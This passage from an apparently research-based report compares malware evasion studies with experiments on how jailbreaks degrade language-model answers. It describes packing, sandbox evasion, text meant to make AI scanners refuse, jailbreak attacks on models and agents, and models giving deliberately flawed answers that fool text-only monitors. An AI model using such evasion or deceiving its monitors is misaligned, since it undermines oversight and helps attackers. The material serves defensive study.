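
The table shows how each tool affected detection and how many copies still worked. The detection scores come from the full collection, and the other columns come from the 250 apps.

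| Tool | Average detection score | Installed, of 250 | Ran the same components, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original apps) | 87% | 250 | – |
| A | 83% | 84 | 67 |
| B (two basic repackaging tools) | 80% | 249 with each | 248 and 246 |
| C | 73% | 213 | 188 |
| D | 63% | 249 | 83 |
| E | 62% | 248 | 237 |
| F | 51% | 49 | 0 |

The results suggest that evading detectors doesn't necessarily damage programs. If it did, the tools that lowered detection most should also have broken the most apps, but only tool F fits this pattern. D and E lowered detection by almost the same amount, yet E left 237 apps working and D only 83. A broke most of its apps while hardly affecting detection.

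Some of the damage looks like the result of faults in the tools, which a programmer could repair, rather than an unavoidable effect of disguise. One of D's changes needed an extra function that the tool left out, so every app with that change crashed. All of F's broken apps raised the same error. Hammad and colleagues expect malware authors to make the extra effort to keep their programs working.

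The study also illustrates why the minimum loss matters more than the average. Across all seven tools, 39% of the copies failed the component test, but an attacker would choose tool E, where only 5% failed. Tool F had the lowest detection score but produced nothing usable, much like a jailbreak that gets past the filter but draws an empty answer.

An attacker can see that a program has crashed, discard it and try another tool, so crashes waste the attacker's effort more than they reduce capability. A program that starts normally but fails at its real task would be more like a wrong answer from a jailbroken model. Tests that only install and start an app are the least likely to detect this failure.

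### Slower and larger programs

A disguised program can also work correctly but less efficiently. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), written for software companies that wanted to hide their methods from rivals, proposed three criteria for judging obfuscation that researchers still use. Potency is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand, resilience is how well the disguise withstands software designed to undo it, and cost is the extra time and memory the program needs.

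Their definition of obfuscation requires the disguised program to behave the same from the user's point of view, but explicitly allows it to be slower or use more memory. They grade the cost on a four-point scale, according to how the extra resources grow with the size of the task, n:

- free: a fixed amount, whatever the size of the task
- cheap: in proportion to n
- costly: in proportion to a higher power of n, such as n²
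- dear: exponentially

Scrambling the names in a program doesn't slow it down, and nobody can fully reverse it because it destroys information. A much slower method is to translate part of the program into an invented machine language and include an interpreter to run it. Collberg and colleagues estimate that each layer of interpretation makes the code about ten times slower, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. They recommend the method only for parts that take up little of the running time or need very strong protection. If the disguised part accounts for 1% of the running time, making it ten times slower adds 9% to the total.

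Overhead, the extra computing resources a disguised program uses, is the easiest of these properties to measure. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the others, which is why *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) proposes replacements. Yet the evasion experiments provide little evidence on speed, even though it is easy to measure. Pierazzi and colleagues timed how long it took to disguise the apps, but not how fast the disguised apps ran. They also compared general statistics of the disguised apps with those of harmless ones, and the vast majority fell within the normal range. Hammad and colleagues tested whether apps ran, but not how fast. *Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation of a well-known obfuscator that works as part of a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. That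 evaluation found only a moderate slowdown.

A moderate slowdown probably matters less to a malware author than to a software company, because the program runs on the victim's computer and the attacker doesn't pay for the extra processing. Speed could still matter for ransomware, which has to encrypt files before anyone notices. The disguise also doesn't have to last. As Kochberger and colleagues observe, malware authors profit if they delay detection until the program has made enough money or done enough damage.

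### Language models as rewriters and detectors

The tools in these studies change programs by fixed rules, so a correct tool always preserves function, but a language model that rewrites code may not. *LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 618 variants of ten malicious Windows programs, which a language model wrote, with people correcting errors. The share of VirusTotal's products that detected the variants fell by about 31 percentage points for one simple program and by 10 to 15 points for three others. Among the variants that were harder to detect than the original, the share that still worked ranged from about 20% to 86% across programs, with a median of about 49%.

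Most antivirus products therefore still caught most of the variants, and for a typical program, about half of the variants that evaded detection no longer worked. That failure rate is much higher than the best rule-based tool's in Hammad and colleagues' study, although the two studies tested different programs in different ways. The most likely explanation is that the model made mistakes when rewriting the code. If so, fewer variants should break as models get better at programming.

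Language models can also serve as detectors. Böke and Torka gave three models 40 short C functions, half safe and half with a security weakness, and asked which were which. They then applied four kinds of obfuscation with a compiler and asked again. ChatGPT-4o fell from 32 correct answers to 21, which is barely better than guessing. Gemini Flash 2.5 fell from 27 to 23 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 26 to 24, differences small enough to be due to chance.

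None of the functions was malware, although Böke and Torka present this as a study of malware detection. Their results show mainly an increase in false alarms after obfuscation, although they conclude that it makes the models miss more of the vulnerable functions. ChatGPT-4o correctly cleared 15 of the 20 safe functions before obfuscation and only 5 afterwards, while the number of vulnerable functions it caught fell from 17 to 16. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 18 vulnerable functions after obfuscation, up from 14. The models seem to have treated strange-looking code as dangerous. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the accuracy figures are of limited use today.

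Conventional detectors can react in the same way. In Hammad and colleagues' study, one kind of obfuscation made several antivirus products more accurate, apparently because its heavy use looked suspicious. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, antivirus companies often classify a program as malicious just because it uses obfuscation or packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs. An obvious disguise can therefore get a program caught even if the program still works, which is why Pierazzi and colleagues' framework requires plausibility. But a defender who blocks everything that looks disguised will also block legitimate software whose makers disguise their code to protect it. One antivirus product wrongly flagged 307 harmless apps to which Hammad and colleagues had applied the same kind of obfuscation.

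### Whether hardened detectors raise the attacker's cost

Defenders can also train or redesign a detector to resist evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on a hardened version of DREBIN that bases its decisions on more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Evading it did take more feature changes, but this made little difference with real programs, because adding one piece of code changes many features at once. Every disguised app the attack produced still evaded the detector, and most took only minutes to make.

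The tool crashed on 20% to 27% of the apps it tried to disguise from the hardened detector, compared with 10% to 15% for the ordinary version. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute all of the crashes to bugs in their prototype, so a better tool might remove this difference. The hardened detector also caught only 69% of the undisguised malicious apps in the test, while the ordinary version caught 90%. This drop was partly due to minor problems in training the hardened detector.

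A different approach is to build a detector in which adding anything to a program can only make it look more suspicious. The attacker then gains nothing by adding harmless material and has to remove or rework features that the malware may need. This counters the easiest kind of disguise, but in earlier work on Windows malware that Pierazzi and colleagues cite, these detectors raised many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average. Pierazzi and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of disguise would get past such detectors.

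The best result for defenders comes from training on realistic attacks. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a type of detector used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The detector reads reports of what a program did when it ran in an isolated test environment. The researchers generated altered reports, allowing only changes that a working program could produce, and retrained the detector on those that fooled it. Almost every attack succeeded at first, but almost none did after a few rounds of attack and retraining.

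Restricting the training to feasible attacks focused the defence on changes that an attacker could actually make, rather than on programs that nobody can build. For an attacker limited to those changes, evasion went from easy to nearly impossible. But the protection depends on the list of changes being complete. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues warn that a detector hardened against one set of changes isn't robust in general, and that the training can even make it easier to evade by other means.

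## What malware in circulation shows about the cost of evasion

Criminals, unlike researchers testing in a laboratory, lose money when a disguised program fails. The disguises they keep using, and the ones they abandon, are therefore evidence of what attackers lose in practice by evading detection.

### Signatures and self-rewriting viruses

Early antivirus scanners searched files for signatures, which are byte sequences known to occur in a particular virus. Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short piece of readable code, the decryptor, which restores the original body before it runs. The virus therefore keeps its whole function, and encryption only makes the file slightly longer and delays the virus briefly. But the decryptor has to stay readable. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) explains that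 early encrypted viruses carried the same decryptor in every copy, so scanners could use it as the signature.

Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor. Some viruses used a limited set of decryptors, while polymorphic viruses generated new ones almost without limit. The lecture slides *Polymorphic & Metamorphic Viruses* (2015) give more than 100 billion possible forms for a decryptor only eight instructions long. The virus body still worked as before. The main difficulty was the skill needed to make every new copy run without errors, which the slides describe as beyond the average virus writer. This soon became easier with the first mutation engine, which appeared in 1991 and was a ready-made component that could turn an encrypted virus into a polymorphic one.

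Antivirus companies often needed days or months to write the detection routine for a single polymorphic virus, according to Symantec's 1996 white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*. They got around the problem with emulators, which work because an encrypted virus has to decrypt itself to run. The scanner runs a suspicious program on an imitation computer until the program has decrypted itself, then looks for the unchanging body. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes how much stronger this made scanners. Perriot's *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* reports that experts widely considered emulation the most powerful defence against polymorphism, although it takes a lot of computation.

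Metamorphic viruses rewrite their own code in each generation, so they have no unchanging body. The changes range from simple substitutions to rewrites that leave little of the original code. Perriot notes that emulation reaches its limits with these viruses. But metamorphism is also riskier for the virus writer, because a mistake anywhere in the virus can stop it from working, whereas a polymorphic virus only has to generate a short decryptor correctly.

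### Repacking as a routine expense

Packers are a simpler way to give malware a new disguise, because they work on a finished program and add a routine that restores it in memory. The malware's author can buy a packer and doesn't need to understand how it works.

The best field data on how often criminals repacked their malware come from pay-per-install services, which secretly install their customers' programs on other people's computers for a fee. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four such services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the services' download software and collected more than a million downloads, containing 9,153 distinct files. Repacking changes a file but not its behaviour, so the researchers could group the files into families by the network traffic they produced and count how often each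 family was repacked.

In August 2010, the average malware family released a new version at least once every 11 days. For ten of the most frequently downloaded families, the average was 6.5 days. One family that kept the same version all month raises that average considerably, and the median is about three days. The table shows five of the ten families.

| Family | Main activity | Versions in August 2010 | Average days between versions |
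|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus software | 100 | 0.4 |
| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 0.8 |
| Rustock | Spam | 15 | 2.1 |
| Gleishug | Click fraud | 15 | 3.6 |
| Nuseek | Click fraud | 2 | 14.1 |

Such frequent repacking suggests that each version was useful only briefly, although some criminals may have repacked on a schedule rather than because a scanner had detected the previous version. Repacking rates also varied widely between families. Gleishug and Nuseek both made money from fake clicks on advertisements, but Gleishug's distributors repacked it about four times as often.

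Each additional version probably took very little effort to produce. One service, Zlob, gave its partners a freshly packed copy of its download program whenever they asked. Caballero and colleagues asked 27 times in a row and received 27 different files, all of which worked.

Caballero and colleagues mention that third parties sold packers, but they give no prices. They do report that the services charged $100 to $180 per thousand computers for installation in the countries most in demand, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones. A criminal can spread the cost of packing over every computer that receives the same version. If a version were installed on 10,000 American computers at $100 per thousand, a $50 packing job would add 5% to the $1,000 bill.

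The services also took care to test their packed download programs against antivirus products before releasing them. They told customers and partners not to use free online scanners for this, because those scanners often pass files on to antivirus companies.

About 8% of the files downloaded from the services in August 2010 produced no network traffic, and the 243 of these that the researchers examined by hand appeared to be corrupted. Most of the 243 also failed on physical computers, so they weren't inactive just because they had detected a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Caballero and colleagues don't say what corrupted the files. Packing may have damaged some of them, but faulty uploads could have too, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how often packing breaks a program.

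### When the disguise looks suspicious

Packing can also make a program more conspicuous. For *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues took 613 harmless programs from a new installation of Windows 10 and packed them with Themida, a commercial product that software companies use to protect their code. They submitted the packed programs to VirusTotal, where more than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them (92%) as malicious.

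Defenders can't block every packed file, because so much legitimate software is packed too. Aghakhani and colleagues examined files that a security company had collected from its customers between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious files contained packed code, and so did up to 50% of the harmless ones, depending on the quarter.

A defender can instead train a detector on both benign and malicious packed programs, so that it doesn't flag a program just for being packed. Aghakhani and colleagues tried this with a range of well-known packers. Their detector still missed 42% of the packed malware from circulation, which they attribute to packing methods absent from the training data. A malware author can therefore gain a lot by switching to a packer the detector wasn't trained on.

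Estimates of how common packing is depend heavily on the method. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, counted only packers that a scanning tool recognised by name, and found them in 3% to 9% of malware from each year between 2016 and 2020. Most of the gap between these figures and 75% probably comes from packers that criminals wrote or modified themselves, though the two samples also differ.

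Some authors pack their programs in a way that doesn't look like packing. Many tools test for packing by measuring entropy, which is how unpredictable the bytes in a file are:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of the file's bytes with value i, and the sum runs over all 256 possible values. A file that repeats a single byte has entropy 0, and a file that uses all 256 values equally often has the maximum of 8. Ordinary program code averages about 6.2. Compression and strong encryption produce much higher values, so a common rule is to treat anything above 7 as packed.

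*Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) studied how often malware gets around this rule. It examined 50,000 malicious Windows files with an entropy below 7, submitted to VirusTotal between 2013 and 2019. Of the 46,295 that ran for long enough to judge, 31.5% unpacked hidden code as they ran. Another 11.6% stored encrypted code in parts of the file that the usual test skips.

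These disguises have drawbacks, but they don't impair the malware's function. Most of the malware authors used very simple encryption, which disturbs the statistics of the code less than strong encryption does but is easier to undo. Others added padding, which makes the file larger. In both cases the program restores its original code before running it, and weak encryption is good enough against a scanner that only measures entropy.

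### Malware that checks where it is running

Packing hides a program from static detection, but a defender can still run the program and watch what it does. Security companies do this in sandboxes, which are isolated test systems, usually virtual machines. Many malware authors responded by making their programs check for signs of analysis, such as a virtual machine or a debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs). If the program finds any, it behaves harmlessly or stops.

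Malware can also evade a sandbox by waiting, because a sandbox that handles thousands of files can spend only a few minutes on each. The security company Deep Instinct (2021) described a packer in circulation that stays inactive for a long time and fills the sandbox's report with useless information. Malware that waits in a sandbox also waits on a victim's computer, which delays the attack.

Criminals whose malware avoids sandboxes can lose victims as well as time, because the malware does nothing on a victim's computer that resembles a sandbox. Of all the drawbacks in the history of malware disguise, this is the closest to a jailbreak tax, because the evasion itself reduces what the malware can achieve.

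Maffia and colleagues measured how common these checks are by running 183,340 Windows programs, most of them malicious, under a tool that recognises 53 techniques for resisting analysis. Where possible, the tool gave the program false information so that it would carry on. The share of malware that used at least one technique was 32.0% in 2016, 29.8% in 2018 and 40.4% in 2020. Among harmless programs it was 8.4%, so using a technique doesn't prove an intention to evade. The researchers excluded four very common techniques from these figures because, in about 92% of cases, programs behaved the same whether or not they received false information.

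Over the same period, checks for virtual machines became less common. A check for one particular brand of virtual machine was the most common evasion technique in 2016 and 2017, but it had dropped out of the top 20 by 2020. Maffia and colleagues suggest that companies had moved many of their servers onto virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would have missed valuable targets. Checks for debuggers became more common, which the researchers attribute to the growing number of skilled analysts. Malware that avoids debuggers also misses few targets, since few victims are running one.

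If this explanation is right, malware authors dropped a form of evasion when it began to make them miss victims and relied more on one that didn't. The measured trend is consistent with the explanation but cannot confirm it, because nobody counted the victims that the malware skipped.

Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) found a smaller change over a longer period. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* analysed 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and reported a "slight increase (12%)" in the prevalence of evasive malware. It also found that malware authors had changed their evasion techniques considerably over the decade.

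Environment checks seem to be optional. Maffia and colleagues found at least one evasive sample in 472 of 679 malware families, but only 33 families used evasive techniques in every sample. Securitysuite, the family that changed its packing more than twice a day, circulated with and without a check for virtual machines. Caballero and colleagues think its distributors may have been using two packers, only one of which included the check. A criminal can thus add or remove this kind of evasion without changing the malware itself.

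Attackers with more resources didn't use these techniques more often. Maffia and colleagues examined 3,601 programs from groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods, and 29.6% used at least one technique, slightly less than ordinary malware in most years. Mantovani and colleagues tested a small sample of such programs and found low-entropy packing in 15%, which was also lower than in ordinary malware. This is possibly because a program written for a few targets is less likely to have a signature, so it needs less disguise.

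Defenders can also exploit malware's attempts to evade analysis. *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) describes a countermeasure that makes ordinary computers look like analysis systems by changing the information Windows gives to programs. Malware that checks for analysis systems then withholds its harmful behavior on these computers too. Its author loses the protected computers as victims unless they remove the checks, which makes the malware easier to study in a sandbox. *Evasive Windows Malware* presents this as a way to limit the spread of infections, not as a replacement for detection, and the evidence comes from a small set of samples. Legitimate programs receive the same false information, which may limit how far defenders can take the method.

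### Disguises that cost the program nothing

Some disguises even make malware smaller and therefore quicker to send. Software developers originally used packers to save disk space, and many packers still compress the program. In the malware that Maffia and colleagues examined, a single compression tool accounted for 75% of the files with a recognisable packer. Once the program has unpacked itself, it does the same as before.

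Attackers can also disguise a program without changing its function by adding text that never runs. The security firm Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (June 2026) describes malicious software packages containing such text, which was meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse them. Conventional detection methods still worked. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a researcher at another firm, JFrog, tested a similar file on several AI systems. Some refused to analyse it, while others identified the malware.

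### What is missing from the field data

Unlike the laboratory experiments, none of these studies compares a disguised program with its undisguised original. The missing comparison matters little for packing, because the original code reappears in memory. It is a serious gap for environment checks, which make malware pass over some victims, because a collection of files contains no trace of those victims.

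Researchers are also limited to malware that somebody has found. To be sure their files were malicious, Mantovani and colleagues kept only those that more than 20 antivirus products had flagged. Every disguise in their sample had therefore failed against at least 21 products by the time they checked, even if it had worked well at first.

The missing cases may be few, but they probably include the most successful disguises. The survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) quotes an industry figure that 64% of antivirus scanners fail to identify 1% of malware after a year, and that figure can only cover malware that someone eventually recognised.

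Maffia and colleagues had a similar problem with evasion techniques. Their tool recognises only publicly documented ones, so it could classify malware that uses an unknown technique as not evasive. Up to 5% of the malware that started showed little activity, and the researchers couldn't tell why. It may have detected their system in an undocumented way, but they thought it more likely that the malware lacked a component or server it needed.

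A different bias makes disguise look more common than it is. Most of these studies count files, and repacking creates new files, so the share of files that use a disguise can be much higher than the share of criminals who do. In August 2010, Securitysuite contributed 100 files to Caballero and colleagues' collection, while a family whose distributors never repacked it contributed one. When Aghakhani and colleagues wrote, VirusTotal received more than 680,000 new files a day, some of them only repacked copies of older malware.

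Failed attempts are also missing. A criminal who broke a program while disguising it, or gave up after a scanner caught every version, may never have released a file for anyone to collect. The pay-per-install customers had working malware, money to spend on installations and access to packers, so their repacking rates show how easily an established criminal business could renew its disguises in 2010. A beginner may have needed many more attempts to produce a first version that worked.

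## The first experiments on the quality of jailbroken answers, 2024 to 2025

Malware researchers can run a disguised program and see whether it still works. Jailbreak researchers have no equally simple test, because a harmful answer may be long and open-ended, and checking it may take an expert. Until 2024, most of them used a yes-or-no measure of success, and many counted any reply that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. Three studies then measured how good the replies were. The percentages below are for models such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones. The studies showed that a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, but their estimates of how often this happens differed.

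### Telling inability from unwillingness

A jailbroken model may answer a forbidden request poorly because the jailbreak only partly overcame its refusal training, or because the jailbreak overcame that training completely but left the model less able to answer. Souly and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with two tests in which the model had little reason to refuse.

For the first test, Souly and colleagues put forbidden questions to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose developer had removed its safety training. Dolphin usually answers such questions without a jailbreak, so if adding one made its answers worse, the jailbreak must have reduced its ability. In the first version of the study, from February 2024, they found that adding a jailbreak almost always made the answers worse. Dolphin scored close to zero on requests written in codes or in languages that are rare in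 training data, because it couldn't understand them. To the researchers' surprise, it also did moderately worse when the jailbreak left the question in plain English and only demanded an unusual format for the answer.

A second language model graded Dolphin's answers for how specific and convincing they were. To check this grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from several models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader's average score was about 0.01 higher than the human raters' average. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave an average 0.48 higher than the raters'. The grader therefore agreed well with ordinary readers, although a convincing falsehood could have misled both.

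The second test used harmless questions, which a model with normal safety training will answer. Souly and colleagues applied ten jailbreaks to 168 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 78% without a jailbreak, below 50% with each of two translation attacks, and 35% with an attack that encoded the question, even though the scoring excluded replies that didn't choose one of the options.

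A fall from 78% to 35% is a jailbreak tax of 55%. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-4 lost 43 points of its 53-point lead over guessing, or 81%. With so few questions, each score could be off by 6 or 7 points either way, which is far too little to explain the fall. But 35% was the worst result of the ten, and an attacker would have no reason to choose that jailbreak.

In the later version of the study, Souly and colleagues repeated both tests with 37 jailbreaks, using GPT-4o for the exam. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower exam scores the most and do the most damage to Dolphin's answers. This suggests a trade-off that every attacker faces, though some of the pattern could come from how the researchers measured refusals. They searched for stock refusal phrases and counted an answer without any as a success. A model that can't decipher a request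 is unlikely to recognise it as harmful, so it may ramble instead of refusing. An attack that only confuses the model would then appear both very good at overcoming refusals and very damaging to the answers.

### A jailbreak that left agents almost as capable

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight simulated tools, usually in a particular order, and to carry information from one step to the next. Most of the marking follows fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent sent a message to the right address. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which shows how well the agent performs when it has no reason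 to refuse.

A single universal jailbreak, adapted from Andriushchenko's earlier work on chatbots, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% of tasks to 16.7%. On the harmful tasks it no longer refused, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o's refusals fell from 48.9% to 13.6%, and it scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks, about 6% lower than its 89.9% on the harmless ones.

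Even that 6% may not all be lost ability. GPT-4o sometimes carried out the steps of a task but replaced the harmful content, for instance by writing a respectful message when the task called for an insulting one. This counts as a failure under the marking rules, though the model could presumably have written the insult.

The harmful and harmless tasks also differ in content, so one set may be slightly harder than the other. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the harmful tasks even before the jailbreak, so its scores on those same tasks can be compared with and without it. Like Dolphin, it shows how a jailbreak affects a model that already complied. It scored 82.2% without the jailbreak and 80.5% with it, a loss of about 2%.

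These results count against the idea that a small loss at each step must grow into a large one over a whole task. The user jailbroke the agent once, at the start, and the agent then worked through several steps almost as well as usual. But Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively easy, and most of the simulated tools returned messages that helped the agent correct itself, such as a report that a file doesn't exist. In a real attack that takes dozens of steps, without such help, a jailbroken agent might lose more capability.

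*AgentHarm* tested only one universal jailbreak, as Nikolić and colleagues later pointed out. That is a serious weakness for estimating the average jailbreak tax, but it matters much less for estimating the minimum. The jailbreak added text around the request but left the request itself in plain English, whereas the attacks that most reduced GPT-4's performance had put the question in a form the model could barely parse.

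### Making models refuse questions with known answers

Neither study had a fully satisfactory way to grade harmful answers. Souly and colleagues relied on a grader's impression of quality, and *AgentHarm* could use fixed rules only because its tasks were simple. Nikolić and colleagues instead took harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They could then jailbreak the models, grade the answers as right or wrong, and compare each model's score with its score before it learned to refuse.

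They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, and competition mathematics problems at several levels. They made models refuse these questions in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic. The second was retraining the model on examples of refusals. The third was rewording the mathematics problems to mention bombs, drugs or other alarming subjects, which triggered the model's existing safety training. The table shows how often each method made models refuse mathematics questions before any jailbreak.

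| Method | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | – | 78.3% | 99.6% | 69.5% |
| Retraining | – | – | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Alarming wording | 92.8% | – | – | – |

Retraining a model to refuse could have made it worse at everything, and that loss could be mistaken for a jailbreak tax. To rule this out, the researchers tested the smallest Llama model on subjects it had not learned to refuse. After learning to refuse mathematics questions, the model scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before.

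The third method is the most realistic because the refusals come from a commercial developer's own safety training. The researchers called the resulting set of questions EvilMath. For example, a question might ask for the sum of one bomb and one bomb instead of one plus one. The rewording should leave the answer unchanged, but a model might do worse because the rewording garbled the question or made it so odd.

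The researchers therefore reworded each problem again with harmless but equally unlikely subjects, such as unicorns and magic potions, and called this set UnicornMath. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model had correctly answered the UnicornMath version. Llama 3.1 405B answered 95.1% of the original school problems correctly but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 56.5% of the UnicornMath problems correctly. Without the UnicornMath control, much of the accuracy lost to rewording would have looked like a jailbreak tax.

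Choosing questions this way may also slightly exaggerate the tax. Some of the correct UnicornMath answers were probably lucky, so the model would have missed a few of those problems on a second attempt even without a jailbreak.

### From almost no loss to 92%

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. Two served as baselines. One added a standing instruction that cancelled the ban on answering, and the other retrained the model to answer again. Of the remaining six, one filled the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers, two searched automatically for text that makes a model comply, and one translated the question. The last two had another language model keep rewriting the prompt until the target answered.

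The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B lost no accuracy on biology or school mathematics when a new instruction cancelled the ban, and it lost little under retraining or the attack based on examples. One of the rewriting attacks reduced its accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 92%, from 93.9% of problems solved to about 8%.

On EvilMath, the two rewriting attacks got an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the attacks tested lowered accuracy by up to 26%. That 26% is the figure closest to real use, since it involves a commercial model and its own refusals. It is far below 92%, but the model, the questions and the source of the refusals all differed, so it is hard to tell which caused the gap.

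The attack based on examples had a low tax, but it got past the ban on biology questions less than 20% of the time. The researchers measured accuracy only on the questions that the model answered, so if these were easier than the rest, the true tax was higher. An attacker would also have had to try many times or give up on most questions.

The researchers then looked for anything that might predict the size of the tax, and found no clear pattern in three places where one might expect it:

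- **Bypass rate.** Attacks that succeeded about equally often had very different taxes. This conflicts with Souly and colleagues' trade-off, but Nikolić and colleagues counted a success only when the model gave an answer in the required format, so rambling replies could not inflate the bypass rate. With only eight attacks, though, they could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.
- **Model size.** The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. But the two larger models were close in ability to begin with, at 93.9% and 95.1% on school mathematics, so the comparison covered a narrow range. Zhu and colleagues later found that the tax does fall as models become more capable.
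- **Difficulty.** One rewriting attack cost Llama 3.1 70B more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but both rewriting attacks did even more damage on the grade-school ones.

The last result doesn't fit well with the theory that a jailbreak uses up some of the limited capacity a model needs for reasoning. If that were so, performance should drop most on problems that leave little capacity to spare. The result is easier to explain if the rewriting attacks lowered performance in some other way, such as by changing the question itself.

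### Whether the rewritten question is still the same question

An attack that rewrites a prompt may lose information that the model needs. If the rewriting changes a number in a mathematics problem, the attacker can get a wrong answer even when the target model reasons perfectly. The error comes from the rewriting, not from a loss of ability under the jailbreak, and a more careful attacker could avoid it.

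Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and instructed the rewriting model to change only the context around the question. For one of the two attacks, they gave this version its own name, but they report the largest losses under the attack's ordinary name. The model may also not have followed the instruction every time, so lost information may explain part of the 92%.

The results of Souly and colleagues give another reason to suspect this. In their tests on ordinary models, the same rewriting attack was among the most effective at drawing useful answers to forbidden questions. Those questions were open-ended, so a paraphrase could still produce a useful reply, whereas changing a single figure spoils a mathematics problem. This would explain why the attack ranked near the top in one study and at the bottom in the other, though the studies also used different models and ways of marking.

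Lost information can't explain the whole tax, because some attacks leave the question intact. Nikolić and colleagues describe using the example-based attack on an EvilMath problem. The model had correctly answered 20 kilograms on the harmless version. Under the jailbreak, it wrote out a detailed solution but misallocated some pay rises and arrived at 7. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, and this attack had a low tax overall. There is stronger evidence from Dolphin, which did moderately worse on readable questions when the jailbreak required an unusual format.

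Some encoding attacks swap the letters of a question according to a fixed rule. The swap is fully reversible, so the question loses no information, and GPT-4's 35% reflects a failure to read it. This is a real loss of ability, but a model that could decode the text reliably would avoid it.

On this reading, the three studies are fairly consistent. The loss of capability was large when the attack made the question hard for the model to read, or perhaps altered it by accident, and small when the question reached the model in plain form. This closely resembles the Android case, in which faulty tools broke disguised apps. The studies tested refusals, not classifiers, so they don't settle whether an attack that leaves the question plain could also get past a separate classifier.

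### Answers that are plausible but false

*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) argues that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, fluent text that the model has made up. It proposes checking whether the content is accurate and would work, as well as whether it sounds harmful.

Models can also give false answers instead of refusing. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors or would be harmless in practice, even when they have other options. This tendency varied unpredictably, even between models from the same family, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

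Panfilov and colleagues tested monitors that judged only the text of the reply, and these false answers fooled all of them. Probes that read the model's internal activations detected the false answers reliably, but outside researchers can't use such probes on a model whose internals are private. Studies that use a grader to judge harmful answers may therefore overstate how much useful help a jailbreak provides, because the grader will give a high score to a specific and convincing fake.

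Tests with harmless questions have the opposite weakness, because a model has no reason to falsify an answer about history or algebra. A jailbreak could therefore leave exam accuracy almost unchanged and still draw false answers to genuinely harmful requests. EvilMath comes closest to covering this case, because its questions look harmful and have known answers. Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors on it could have been deliberate in Panfilov and colleagues' sense, but the score alone does not distinguish these from ordinary mistakes.

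More capable models were better at producing convincing fakes, so greater capability may reduce accidental errors under a jailbreak while making deliberate errors harder to spot. Developers still can't rely on deliberate errors as protection while nobody can predict which models will make them.

Some researchers have tried to produce the effect on purpose. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, trained models so that if a jailbreak does succeed, the answer is more likely to be useless. They used an open-weight model without safeguards to write "honeypots", which are replies that look harmful to automated judges but contain nothing a person could use. The training penalises both honeypots and truly harmful answers, so the model should still refuse if it can. A further penalty ranks one failure above the other:

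penalty = −log σ(β × (s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m))

Here s is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a reply, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant m sets how far the honeypot's score s should exceed the harmful answer's, and β sets how sharply the penalty changes with the gap between them. The penalty is close to zero when the honeypot's score is much higher, and it grows as the harmful answer's score overtakes it.

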